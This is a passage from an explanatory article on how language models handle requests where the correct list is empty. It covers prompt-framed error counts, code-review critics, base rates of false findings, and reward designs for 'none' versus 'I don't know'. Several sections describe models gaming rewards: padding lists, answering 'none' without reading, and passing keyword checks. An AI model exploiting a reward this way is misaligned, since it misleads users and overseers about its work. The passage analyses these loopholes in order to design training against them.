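6. It looks for similar names among the open invoices and finds one from Harlow Heating.

The assistant can then reply:

> The accounts system shows no unpaid invoices from Harlow Plumbing. All 14 of its invoices are marked "settled". The records run to 3 December, and I could not check the shared inbox for newer invoices. There is an open invoice for £240 from Harlow Heating, which is listed as a different supplier.

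If the assistant had replied "none" after the first search, it would have been right about the accounts system only by luck, because the search for "unpaid" would have returned zero rows however many invoices were open. In the later steps, the assistant established that the accounts system has no open invoice from this supplier, and it limited its claim to that system. The last sentence of the reply also lets the user correct the answer if they know that Harlow Heating is the same firm under a new name.

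## Looking for errors in text or code that has none

When a user writes "list the bugs", there may well be none, especially if the code is short or someone has already reviewed it. But a program doesn't mark its errors the way an accounts system marks open invoices, so an assistant that reads the code and finds no bugs can't be sure there are none.

When an assistant finds no errors, an honest reply describes how it checked, as in "I read all three functions and found no errors, but I did not run them." A plain "none" is justified only for narrow kinds of error, such as syntax errors, which a compiler can rule out.

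### When the prompt states how many errors there are

Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, measured how much a number stated in the prompt changes the list of errors an LLM gives. The test used 123 four-sentence passages from English learners' essays. An annotator had marked three to seven errors in each passage.

Six models received every passage with each of five prompts. One prompt asked whether the text had any grammatical errors and told the model to list them if so. Another stated that the text contained errors. The other three gave an exact number of errors, which was the annotator's count, two fewer, or two more. The table shows how many more errors, on average, each model listed than the annotator did.

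| Model | No number | Two too few | True number | Two too many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | −1.7 | 0.0 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.3 | −1.3 | +0.1 | +2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | −1.6 | 0.0 | +2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | −1.7 | 0.0 | +1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.1 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.8 | −3.0 | −2.8 | −2.9 |

The highest and lowest stated numbers differ by four. The GPT and Claude models' lists grew by 82% to 94% of that difference, while the Gemini models' lists barely changed. But the Gemini models listed only about half as many errors as the annotator under every prompt, so their steadier lists don't make them better judges.

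A prompt that states the wrong number of errors can make a model pad its list or leave out real errors. In one passage with four marked errors, GPT-4o found only "theirselves" when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt stated six, the model added five entries that the annotator had not marked. In another passage, Claude Haiku 4.5 listed 11 errors when the prompt gave no number, including the misspelling "intesively". When the prompt stated two, the model listed two and left out the misspelling.

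Yang calls GPT-4o's five extra entries invented. Four concern a space before a punctuation mark, and Haiku reported similar spaces in its passage. The usual files for this set of essays have spaces around punctuation, so the models may have seen real spaces that the annotator had no reason to mark. That could also explain part of GPT-5.4's excess of seven.

For each model, stating only that errors exist added less than one entry on average. Every passage contained errors, so the test can't show how the same statement affects answers about a correct passage.

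Stating the number of errors in the prompt also invalidates any test that scores the length of the list. When the prompt gave the true number, GPT-5.4's score for the right count rose from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for locating the errors stayed at 0.20.

### Longer reviews find more bugs and invent more

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then rated several reviews of the altered code. A reward model trained on these ratings then scored CriticGPT's reviews during training.

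CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. But longer reviews, which tended to catch more bugs, also contained more invented bugs and more nitpicks, meaning trivial complaints. OpenAI therefore added a setting to control the trade-off. The system generated 28 candidates for each review and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + m × number of passages criticised

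where m is the setting. A higher m favours reviews that criticise more passages, whether or not the criticism is right. To create the candidates, the system forced the model to quote passages and comment on them, which probably left little room for an empty review.

CriticGPT also got little practice with correct code during training. Most of the code had an inserted bug, because the contractors agreed less about reviews of unaltered code, and training on those reviews produced worse critics. Training mostly on buggy code is a sensible way to build a bug finder, but it doesn't teach a model when to report nothing.

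Unaltered code isn't necessarily correct. CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless. A test that used such data as its "clean" examples would have counted those correct findings as false alarms.

Contractors who edited CriticGPT's reviews caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. CriticGPT is long obsolete, but developers of newer review tools still have to choose between longer and shorter reviews.

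### An empty list only if "absolutely certain"

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested review agents on 174 pull requests, or proposed changes to a program. Each had introduced a bug, later fixed, into an open-source Python project. The agents reviewed the original change under one of two settings.

In the single-pass setting, the model was told to list potential bugs and to return an empty list if it found none. In the second setting, the model first listed only the bugs it was confident about and then revised its review. For the revision, it was told that its first review had probably missed important bugs and that it should keep doubtful entries. The revision prompt ended with "Return [] only if you're absolutely certain no bugs exist."

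The brackets stand for an empty list. Hardly anyone can be absolutely certain that a program has no bugs, so a model that took the sentence literally would always list something, as if the schema required one of the minimum counts that Barali and Paudel tested.

Three other models judged every comment. The table shows the share of known bugs each agent found and the share of its comments that were wrong or unhelpful, averaged across the three judges.

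| Model | Bugs found, single pass | Bugs found, with revision | Bad comments, single pass | Bad comments, with revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.9% | 33.0% | 13.8% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.4% | 33.7% | 31.0% | 27.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.0% | 21.6% | 35.5% | 31.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.1% | 13.4% | 46.7% | 38.8% |

All four models found more of the known bugs with revision, and a smaller share of their comments was bad. The number of bad comments could still have risen if the reviews got longer. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the "absolutely certain" sentence, because the two settings differ in their first prompts and number of passes.

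The figures for bad comments are much less reliable than those for bugs found. GPT-5.4 rated 4.5% of GPT-5-mini's single-pass comments as bad, while DeepSeek V4 Flash rated 63.4% of the same comments as bad. The instructions favoured low figures by telling the judges to label a comment "noise" only if it seemed really annoying or unhelpful. People also found the task difficult. When three developers labelled 60 comments, pairs of them agreed on 48% to 75% of them.

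The first version of the benchmark, described in *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, March 2026), gave the opposite result for bad comments. Searching again for missed bugs raised GPT-5.2's share of bad comments from 16% to 34% and GPT-5-mini's from 26% to 52%, though both models also found more known bugs. Pereira and colleagues suggested that GPT-5-mini could not reject the idea that more bugs existed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the comments in both versions and rated GPT-5.2's single-pass reviews about the same each time, so a change of judge doesn't explain the reversal. The cause is unclear, so developers who add a second pass should count its false findings themselves.

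All 174 pull requests had introduced a bug, so an empty list was always wrong. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often the prompt makes a model invent a bug in a bug-free change, which is the main risk of the prompt's wording.

### Most findings on real projects can be right

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) is the best evidence that current models mostly report real bugs. It collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 open-source projects fixed in the 18 months after January 2025, then asked coding agents to find bugs in the January 2025 versions.

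At most 8.1% of any agent's findings matched a bug that the maintainers had fixed, but the maintainers had not fixed every bug, so the unmatched findings were not necessarily padding. The researchers therefore gave 100 findings from each of nine models to a panel of AI judges, which had to demonstrate each bug on a realistic input. Three of the four models on the panel were also among the nine. The panel confirmed 85% of the findings on which it reached a verdict. The rate was 89% to 95% for most models, but 64% to 73% for Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3.

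One of the researchers checked 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts. The researcher and the panel both reached a conclusion on 131 of them, and agreed on 93% of those. This makes the overall result fairly convincing, although both figures leave out the findings that were hardest to judge.

Even when most of the reported bugs are real, many can be false. Muse Spark reported about 8,400 findings per run, so at its error rate roughly 2,300 to 3,000 of them would be wrong. Many of the real bugs may also matter little to the maintainers. Paina and colleagues estimate that more than two thirds of the valid bugs would still be unfixed after ten years at the maintainers' current pace.

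The number of findings also depended heavily on how often the researchers asked. GPT-5.6 Luna reported 65 bugs across all 20 projects when it reviewed each project in a single session. When the researchers split the files into 740 groups and asked about each group separately, it reported 2,774, or nearly four per request.

### Why clean code needs a separate test

The panel measured what share of the reported bugs were real. Judging how a model behaves on clean code requires the share of clean files in which it reports a bug. A model can report a bug in every clean file and still do very well on the panel's measure.

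A reviewer that reports exactly one bug in every file could be right 85% of the time in a project where 85 of 100 files have a bug. It would also invent a bug in each of the 15 clean files. The projects in *PROBE* had thousands of bugs, so an agent that always reported something would often have been right, and the test had no clean project for comparison.

False findings matter most when faults are rare. Suppose a company has 1,000 files, 20 of them faulty, and a reviewer that flags 90% of the faulty files and 10% of the sound ones. It will flag 18 faulty files and 98 sound ones, so only 16% of its 116 findings will be real.

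In general, if p is the share of files that are faulty, d the share of faulty files that the reviewer flags, and f the share of sound files that it flags, then

share of findings that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The same reviewer can look excellent or useless depending on p:

| Faulty files in 1,000 | Real findings | False findings | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
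| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |

With 20 faulty files, catching every fault would add only two real findings, while halving the false-alarm rate would remove 49 false ones. To make at least half the findings real, the reviewer would have to flag no more than 1.8% of sound files.

A second check can help a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's. A check that passed 90% of the real findings and 10% of the false ones would leave about 16 real findings and 10 false ones. Running the same model again is unlikely to do as well. When Paina and colleagues kept only the bugs that GPT-5.6 Luna reported in all ten of its runs, the share that matched the maintainers' fixes rose from 7.0% to only 10.5%. This suggests that repetition is a weak filter, though the match rate doesn't directly measure false findings.

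The reviewer's empty answers are much more reliable than its findings. It reports nothing for 884 files, and 882 of them have no faults. But this is partly because faults are rare. A reviewer that never flagged anything would be correct on 98% of the files.

### Training on faulty and repaired code

A model can learn what sound code looks like from examples, but poorly chosen examples can make it worse at judging code. Public collections of security flaws mostly contain vulnerable functions and no harmless ones. In *Cyber-JEV*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on a mix of these collections and ordinary labelled code. The model apparently learned to recognise the collections by their coding style, and it flagged 94.0% of 1,924 harmless functions taken from the files that contained the flaws.

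Their remedy was to train on matched groups. Each group has a vulnerable function, usually its repaired version, and up to two functions from the same file that the repair left unchanged. The model gives each function a score, and training minimises

loss = log(e^s₀ + e^s₁ + … + e^sₘ) − s₀

where s₀ is the score of the vulnerable function and the other scores belong to the harmless ones. The loss shrinks as s₀ rises above the others. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so recognising the project's style gains the model nothing. A separate part of the training uses the ordinary labelled code to keep scores comparable between projects.

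Adding only repaired versions reduced false alarms on the harmless functions from 94.0% to 89.9%. The full method, which also used the unchanged functions, reduced them to 41.5%. A model trained on the labelled code alone didn't score these functions higher than other harmless ones, so part of this improvement only undoes damage from the first mixture.

The full method also didn't teach the model to recognise a repair reliably. On 271 pairs from the main test, the model scored the vulnerable version above the repaired one 47.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing but better than the 32.8% for the model trained on labelled code alone.

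Faults were rare in the main test, where 322 of the 7,270 functions were vulnerable. At the threshold the researchers had set in advance, the model flagged 301 of these and 3,617 harmless functions, so only about 8% of the functions it flagged were vulnerable. A threshold that flagged 1% of harmless functions would have produced 69 false alarms but caught only 33 of the vulnerable functions.

This model gives scores, so a security team can start with the highest and stop when it runs out of time. An assistant that writes a list has to decide where to stop, and the user doesn't see which candidates it almost included.

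### Counting false findings without proving code clean

Testers can also use matched pairs to test written lists. They can ask an assistant to list the bugs in a faulty function and, in a separate conversation, in its repaired version. If the assistant reports the original bug in both, its report on the repaired version is false, even if that version has other, undiscovered bugs. None of the studies above tested written lists this way.

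For text, the tester could correct the errors that an annotator marked in a passage and then give the assistant both versions. Neither prompt should specify a number of errors or state that errors exist. The tester should report how often the assistant found the known errors in the original version and how often it still reported them after they were corrected.

This test gives only a lower bound on false findings, because the assistant may also invent a different error in the repaired version. A person would need to check a sample of the other entries, preferably without knowing which version each came from.

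## Working out which rewards make an empty answer pay

Before training, a developer can calculate whether a correct empty answer or a padded list would get the higher average reward.

### One answer or none

Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ, a penalty that the developer chooses. If the model's answer has a chance p of being right, answering earns on average

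p − λ(1 − p)

This is more than 0, the reward for abstaining, only if

p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the threshold is one half, so the model should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong. With λ = 0, the model does best by always guessing. Kalai and colleagues found this incentive in most tests. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) suggests λ = 100 for medical diagnosis, which would require the model to be 99% sure before answering.

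For a known success rate p, the same formula gives the break-even penalty, λ = p / (1 − p). In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) measured a small model that got 70.1% of its answers to school maths problems right. Its break-even penalty is 0.701 / 0.299, or 2.34. With a higher penalty, its average answer is worth less than "I don't know".

That figure comes from treating all the problems as equally hard. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time on half of them and 45.2% on the rest, which averages 70.1%. With a penalty of 4, answering everything earns −0.50 per problem, abstaining on everything earns 0, and answering only the easier half and abstaining on the rest earns 0.38. A penalty above the break-even point can still produce a useful model, but only if the model can predict which problems it will get right.

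Developers sometimes write the same rule with different numbers. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of 1 for success, c for a safe fallback and 0 for an error, so an attempt has the higher expected reward when p > c. Adding the same amount to all three rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change which reply earns most. A fallback reward of 0.8 is therefore the same rule as a penalty of 4 for an error.

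Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, object that a fixed reward for abstaining ignores how hard each question is. They derive a reward of 1 − 2p, where p is the model's current success rate on that question. Abstaining would earn 1 on a question the model always gets wrong and −1 on one it always gets right. But if a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so abstaining earns more exactly when p is below one half. This is the same break-even point as with the fixed reward. The new reward only doubles the gap between the rewards for abstaining and answering, which strengthens the training signal without making the model more cautious.

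Stating the penalty in the prompt does not replace training with it. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of 2025 that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, with error rates above 10%. With a 10% error rate and a 100-point penalty, always abstaining would have scored about nine points more per question than answering.

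### A reward for each item

The simplest reward for a list gives +1 for each right entry and −λ for each wrong one. The expected reward for the whole list is the sum of the expected rewards for its entries, so the model can judge each candidate separately, even if the candidates depend on one another. It should list the candidates whose chance of being right is above λ / (1 + λ) and leave out the rest. If no candidate is above that threshold, the best list is empty.

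The table shows the average reward for listing each of three candidates, whose chances of being right are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Candidate | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.3 | +0.30 | +0.13 | −0.40 | −1.10 |
| 0.1 | +0.10 | −0.13 | −0.80 | −1.70 |
| Best list | All three | The first two | The first | Empty |

With λ = 1, listing all three would earn −1.00 on average, and listing only the first earns +0.20.

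A developer who worries more about missing items can also subtract μ for each one the model leaves out. The threshold then falls to λ / (1 + λ + μ). With λ = 1 and μ = 2 it is one quarter, so the model should list the second candidate as well.

A model can make the same comparison partway through a reply. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) analyse a model that abstains as soon as its expected reward from continuing falls below the reward for abstaining. They prove that if the model knows its expected reward, it never does worse on average than the same model without the option to abstain. Stopping in their setting discards the answer, but a model that stops a list keeps the entries it has already written, so its decision depends only on whether any remaining candidate is worth adding.

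#### When wrong entries cost nothing

Several rewards that researchers have used fit the λ = 0 column. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), the reward counts how many of K candidate answers are right. This is reasonable when the developer wants K guesses, but it gives the model an incentive to fill all K places even if only one right answer exists. If the model chooses the length, nothing limits the list. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that rewards of this type led some models to write lists of more than 100 items.

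The remedy proposed there is to scale the reward down as the list gets longer. That can shorten lists when at least one entry is right. But when no entry can be right, every list has a correctness reward of zero. Scaling doesn't change that, so the model gains nothing by stopping.

A penalty for wrong entries works better. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) describes training a model to call chemistry tools. Adding precision to the reward raised the F1 of the model's tool choices from 33% to 95%, and the number of calls came within 0.1 of the correct number on average.

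### F1 as the reward

Many developers would use F1 as the reward because they already report it. An error lowers F1 more when the answer set is small. *PinGround* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the answer set has n items and the list is otherwise perfect, adding one wrong entry lowers F1 by 1 / (2n + 1) and omitting one right entry lowers it by 1 / (2n − 1). For n = 1, these reductions are 0.33 and 1. For n = 10, they are about 0.05 each.

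When the correct answer is an empty list, the first wrong entry lowers F1 from 1 to 0, provided that a correct empty list scores 1. Further wrong entries don't lower it any more. As a reward, F1 therefore strongly discourages starting a list in this case, but doesn't discourage adding to one that has been started.

#### When "none" has the highest expected F1

*On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers* (Waegeman, Dembczyński and colleagues, 2013) shows how to choose the list with the highest expected F1. It also scores a correct empty list as 1, so the expected F1 of "none" is the chance that the answer set is empty. The method finds the best list of each length, then compares these lists with "none". With 20 candidates there are more than a million possible lists, but the method needs only about 400 numbers, which a developer can estimate by sampling answers from the model and counting.

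Suppose the answer set has a 0.4 chance of being empty and, for each of three items, a 0.2 chance of containing only that item.

| Reply | Chance of a match | F1 if it matches | Expected F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Two items | 0.4 | 2/3 | 0.27 |
| All three items | 0.6 | 1/2 | 0.30 |
| "None", if a correct empty list scores 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| "None", if a correct empty list scores 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

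If a correct empty list scores 1, answering "none" has the highest expected score. If it scores 0, listing all three items does, even though at least two of them must be wrong and there is a 40% chance that all three are. A model trained on the second rule would learn to pad its lists solely because of one line in the scoring program.

The better rule has a problem too, because "none" has the highest expected F1 in this example even though the set has an item 60% of the time. In general, if there are n equally likely single items, "none" scores best when the chance of an empty set exceeds 2 / (n + 3). That threshold is one third for three items and only 10% for 17. The more items the model's guesses are spread across, the less sure it has to be that the set is empty for "none" to score best.

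F1 can also reward hedging when only one answer is possible. In ReWiSe's 20 votes on where Nicolae Martinescu died, Bucharest got six, "None" five and Paris four. If each answer's share of the votes is taken as its probability of being correct, Bucharest alone has an expected F1 of 0.30 and "none" has 0.25. Listing both Bucharest and Paris has a higher expected F1, 0.33, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

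A reward per item with λ = 1 would favour an empty list here, because no city is more likely right than wrong. The empty list's expected F1 would be 0.25 instead of 0.33. Waegeman and colleagues prove that including only items that are more likely right than wrong can lower expected F1 by as much as 0.5. So a model trained with a reward per item may rank lower on an F1 leaderboard while giving fewer false entries.

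#### Diluting F1

Some rewards use only a small share of F1. *A²Search* (2025) trains a search agent with a reward that, for a reply containing a right answer, amounts to

(1 − α) + α × F1

where α sets how much the extra entries matter. Suppose exactly one answer is right and the model can be certain of including it by listing ten. The F1 of that list is 2/11, or 0.18. With α = 0.2, the list earns 0.84, so a single answer would need to be more than 84% likely to beat it. With α = 0.8, it earns 0.35, and a single answer only has to be more than 35% likely. In training, the agent quickly learned to list many answers at α = 0.2 and settled on nearly one at α = 0.8.

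### Why "none" and "I don't know" need different rewards

With λ = 2, the best list for the candidates at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 was empty. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 75%. The model is right to list nothing, but it should say "I don't know" rather than "none", because "none" would probably be wrong.

Unlike "I don't know", "none" can be false. If both earned the same fixed reward, a false "none" would score as well as "I don't know", and the reward would not train the model to work out which reply was true. If both earned full marks when the correct list was empty, as a blank does in the AKBC contest, the model would get full marks for saying it didn't know.

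"I don't know" should therefore earn a fixed reward, such as 0, and "none" should earn +1 when true and lose μ when false. If e is the chance that the set is empty and "I don't know" earns 0, "none" has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" when e > μ / (1 + μ). This is the same rule as for single-answer questions, with "none" as the answer.

The scoring program must be able to check an answer of "none", which is difficult when the task is to find errors. Bottman and Oblomkov study a scheme that gives a reward of 0.3 whenever the model calls a program correct, whether or not it is. The scheme rewards a bug report only if the model supplies an input on which the program fails. One of their models found such an input in 73.5% of its attempts on buggy programs. For an honest attempt on those programs to earn more on average than a false "correct", the reward for a confirmed bug must exceed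 0.3 / 0.735, or about 0.41.

Raising the reward for reporting bugs much further can make a model report them in correct programs too. A better approach is to train on material where the correct answers are known, such as emails with a checked answer key or code with a planted bug.

### A payoff table

This table gives separate rewards for answering "none", answering "I don't know" and giving a list. The rewards follow from the calculations above, but nobody has trained a model with them.

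| Reply | Answer set is empty | Answer set has items |
|---|---|---|
| "None" | +1 | −2 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
| A list | −1 for each entry | +1 for each right entry, −1 for each wrong one |

Listing a candidate has a positive expected reward if the candidate is more than one half likely to be right, and answering "None" does if the set is more than two thirds likely to be empty. These conditions can't both hold, because if the set is more than two thirds likely to be empty, each candidate is less than one third likely to be right.

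The reward penalizes a false "none" more than a false entry because the reader is less likely to notice it. Li and colleagues make a similar choice in PinGround, where a model looks for objects near points in an image. A false "None" for a large region stops the search there, so the penalty grows with the number of objects missed, up to three.

In the F1 example with the 0.4 chance of an empty set, "none" now has an expected reward of 0.4 − 2 × 0.6, or −0.8, and the best one-item list has −0.6. "I don't know" correctly gets the highest reward, 0.

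### Looking for loopholes

A developer can test the table by calculating the reward from following some fixed habits. The table here gives the average reward per question for two training mixes, assuming each non-empty set has one item.

| Habit | 4 in 10 sets empty | 9 in 10 sets empty |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right on half of each kind, "I don't know" on the rest | 0.5 | 0.5 |
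| Always "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
| Always "none" | −0.8 | 0.7 |
| Always three entries, including the right one if it exists | −1.8 | −2.8 |

When nine in ten sets are empty, a model that always answers "none" without reading the document earns more reward than one that answers half the questions correctly and admits ignorance on the rest. Always answering "none" earns more than 0 whenever more than two thirds of the sets are empty. To prevent this when nine in ten are empty, the penalty for a false "none" would have to be at least 9, and the model would then need to be 90% sure a set was empty before answering "none" had a positive expected reward. Using fewer empty sets is a milder fix.

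The share of training emails with no requests also affects how the model answers in real use. Suppose a feature is three times as common in emails with no requests as in the others. If half the training emails have no requests, an email with this feature has a 75% chance of having none, and answering "none" earns more reward. If only one in ten emails has no requests in real use, the chance is 25%, and a model that still answers "none" whenever it sees the feature will be wrong three times in four. The training mix should therefore be close to the real one, unless that mix would let a model earn more reward by answering "none" without reading the email.

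#### Evidence from a similar table

In *Teaching MLLMs to Say No*, Yang, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained a model to draw a box around a described object or reply "None". If the object was present, the reward was 1 for a correct box, 0 for a wrong box and −1 for "None". If it was absent, the reward was 1 for "None" and 0 for a box. Half the training images lacked the object.

Before training, the model drew a correct box for 73.6% of the objects that were present. If it couldn't tell whether an object was present, always drawing a box would earn an average reward of 0.37, and always replying "None" would earn 0. Without the penalty for wrongly replying "None", always giving that reply would earn 0.50, more than always drawing a box.

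In a real run, removing the penalty for a false "None" lowered accuracy on present objects from 69.0% to 63.5%. The researchers also halved the weight of the updates from absent objects, which works roughly like including half as many. Without that step, accuracy was 60.9%. "None" can become a shortcut even when only half the sets are empty, probably because it is easier to learn than drawing a correct box. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same images, which also lacks the penalty, reduced accuracy to 30.1%.

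#### Other ways to exploit the table

A model can also learn to answer "I don't know" by default. If fewer than half of its entries are right at the start of training, its lists lose reward on average and an empty answer scores higher. The model may then stop producing lists before its accuracy has improved. Arora and colleagues prove that in standard training the updates shrink in proportion to the probability of the model's other replies, so a model that almost always answers "I don't know" gets almost no training signal to produce lists again. The developer should measure the starting accuracy and, if it is low, begin with a smaller penalty.

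Splitting one request into two entries would earn +2 if both matched the same item in the key. Each item in the key should earn credit only once, and repeats should count as wrong, because a score of 0 wouldn't penalize them. The program should also score any items listed after the word "none", or a model could answer "none" and still add items without penalty.

A lucky "none" is harder to catch, because the table gives it the same reward as a "none" the model reached by checking. In a second stage of training, Yang and colleagues gave a reward of 0.2 for a correct "None" and up to 0.8 more for naming the detail that didn't match the image. In the table above, cutting the reward for an unexplained "none" to 0.2 would raise the confidence needed to give that answer from 67% to 91%. The program then has to check the explanation, and a model could easily pass a check that only looks for certain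 words without understanding.

The table also gives no credit for saying that a short list is complete. If a user asks for five requests and the email has two, the useful reply lists those two and says there are no others. The developer could score "no others" as a separate claim, worth +1 if true, −2 if false and 0 if the model doesn't make it. "None" would then be an empty list with that claim, and "I don't know" an empty list without it. A model that is certain of two items and 90% sure that there are no more would gain 0.7 on average by adding the claim. Adding a third item with a 10% chance of being right would instead lose 0.8 on average.

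## Training models to leave lists short

Rewarding a model for correctly giving an empty answer teaches it something only if some of the training requests have nothing to list, so the choice of requests matters as much as the payoff table.

### Choosing the training requests

A training set for lists should include documents with no items, a few items and many items, so that the length of the right answer depends on the document. Developers can also add matched pairs that differ only in whether an item exists. If the task is to list requests, one email might say "Could you send me the invoice?" and its partner "I have sent you the invoice." The emails have the same topic and nearly the same length, so a model that relies on topic or length will get one of them wrong.

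In the training data, the number of items requested should vary independently of the correct answer. For example, the same email can appear with requests for one item, five items and no particular number, with the same correct list each time. The number then doesn't help the model predict how long the list should be.

Researchers have only partly tested how to train models to leave lists short. Several studies mixed unanswerable questions into the training data, at shares between 1% and 50%, and several used matched pairs. But these studies trained on questions with one answer, so they could not vary the length of the list or the number of items requested. They also did not compare matched pairs with unpaired examples. The *Cyber-JEV* study of code made that comparison, and the repaired versions reduced false alarms only slightly.

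### Labelling what the model does not know

The older approach bases the training data on which questions the model can already answer. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer every training question once and compared its answers with the key. They added "I am sure" after the correct answer to each question the model got right and "I am unsure" after the correct answer to each one it got wrong, then fine-tuned the model on these examples. At test time, the model gave an answer followed by one of the two phrases.

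R-Tuning was better than ordinary fine-tuning at ranking right answers above wrong ones in 10 of 12 comparisons, although six of those gains were under one percentage point. A variant sorted the questions without an answer key by asking the model each one ten times and marking the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure. It generally ranked answers even better than the original method.

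Later studies usually train the model to say "I don't know" instead of answering, rather than to add a remark to its answer. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) extends this to models that read retrieved passages. These models are trained to refuse when they lack the knowledge to answer even with the passages.

These labels record which questions the model can't answer correctly, so they are unsuitable for deciding when the target should be "none". A question that the model gets wrong usually has an answer. If a developer wrote "none" as the target for such questions, the model would learn to answer "none" when there are items to list. Labels for "none" have to come from a checked answer key.

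### Reinforcement learning with and without prior fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model already gives now and then, so a model that never answers "I don't know" in training is never rewarded for it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fine-tuning the model first solves this problem. It compared reinforcement learning alone with two versions that first fine-tuned the model to answer "I don't know", one on a random 30% of the training questions and the other on the questions the model had got wrong, as in R-Tuning.

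A right answer earned 1, a wrong one lost 1, and the researchers varied the reward for "I don't know". On multiple-choice medical questions, reinforcement learning alone was enough to change how often the models abstained:

| Reward for "I don't know" | Accuracy at which answering pays | Granite-3.3-2B abstained | Qwen-3-4B abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
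| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

The second column comes from the break-even formula and explains most of the pattern. Before training, Granite was right on about 48% of the questions it answered. It mostly kept answering when the threshold was below that and mostly stopped when it was higher. Qwen was right on about 71%, which is above every threshold in the table, and it never stopped entirely.

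On open-ended maths problems, by contrast, Granite answered "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time before training and never after reinforcement learning alone. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the lack of abstentions to reward. That is probably part of the explanation, but the reward for abstaining was −0.25 and the model's accuracy rose to 66%, so answering also earned more reward on average.

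Prior fine-tuning did make Granite abstain on these problems, at a high price:

| Training on maths | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 66% | 34% | 0% | 66% |
| After random "I don't know" labels | 35% | 26% | 39% | 57% |
| After labels based on the model's errors | 21% | 34% | 44% | 39% |

The last version gave as many wrong answers as reinforcement learning alone, but only a third as many right ones. A model that had learned which problems to decline would be more accurate on the ones it answered, but both fine-tuned versions were less accurate. The comparison is rough because the fine-tuned versions had a different reward for abstaining (−0.5) and the test had only about 100 questions.

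Jha and colleagues suspect that the labels based on errors did badly because the model output "I don't know" about 60% of the time after fine-tuning on them, compared with about 30% after fine-tuning on random labels. They suggest a smaller share, perhaps 10% to 30%, but did not test one. Random labels are a bad idea for lists at any share, because most of the "none" labels would be false.

### Training on problems that always have an answer

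Most reinforcement learning for reasoning uses problems with known answers, so a refusal never earns a reward. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) reports that four small models all became less likely to refuse unanswerable questions after this kind of training on competition maths problems. In some cases the refusal rate fell by more than 80%, even though the prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer.

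To fix this, the researchers had the model o3-mini make training problems unanswerable. It could delete a necessary fact, make a condition vague or contradictory, refer to something that was not in the problem, or remove the question itself. It could also leave a problem alone if every change would be too obvious. For example, deleting the speaking rate from a problem about the length of a speech works well, but a clock that reads 25:15 is too obvious.

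A model earned 1 for answering an answerable problem correctly or refusing an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else. When altered problems replaced 10% of the training set, refusals returned in three of the four models:

| Model | Refused altered problems, without and with the 10% | Right on school maths (GSM8K) | Right on competition maths (AMC 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
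| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The competition test has only 40 problems, but all four models did worse on it. The smallest model lost accuracy there without learning to refuse.

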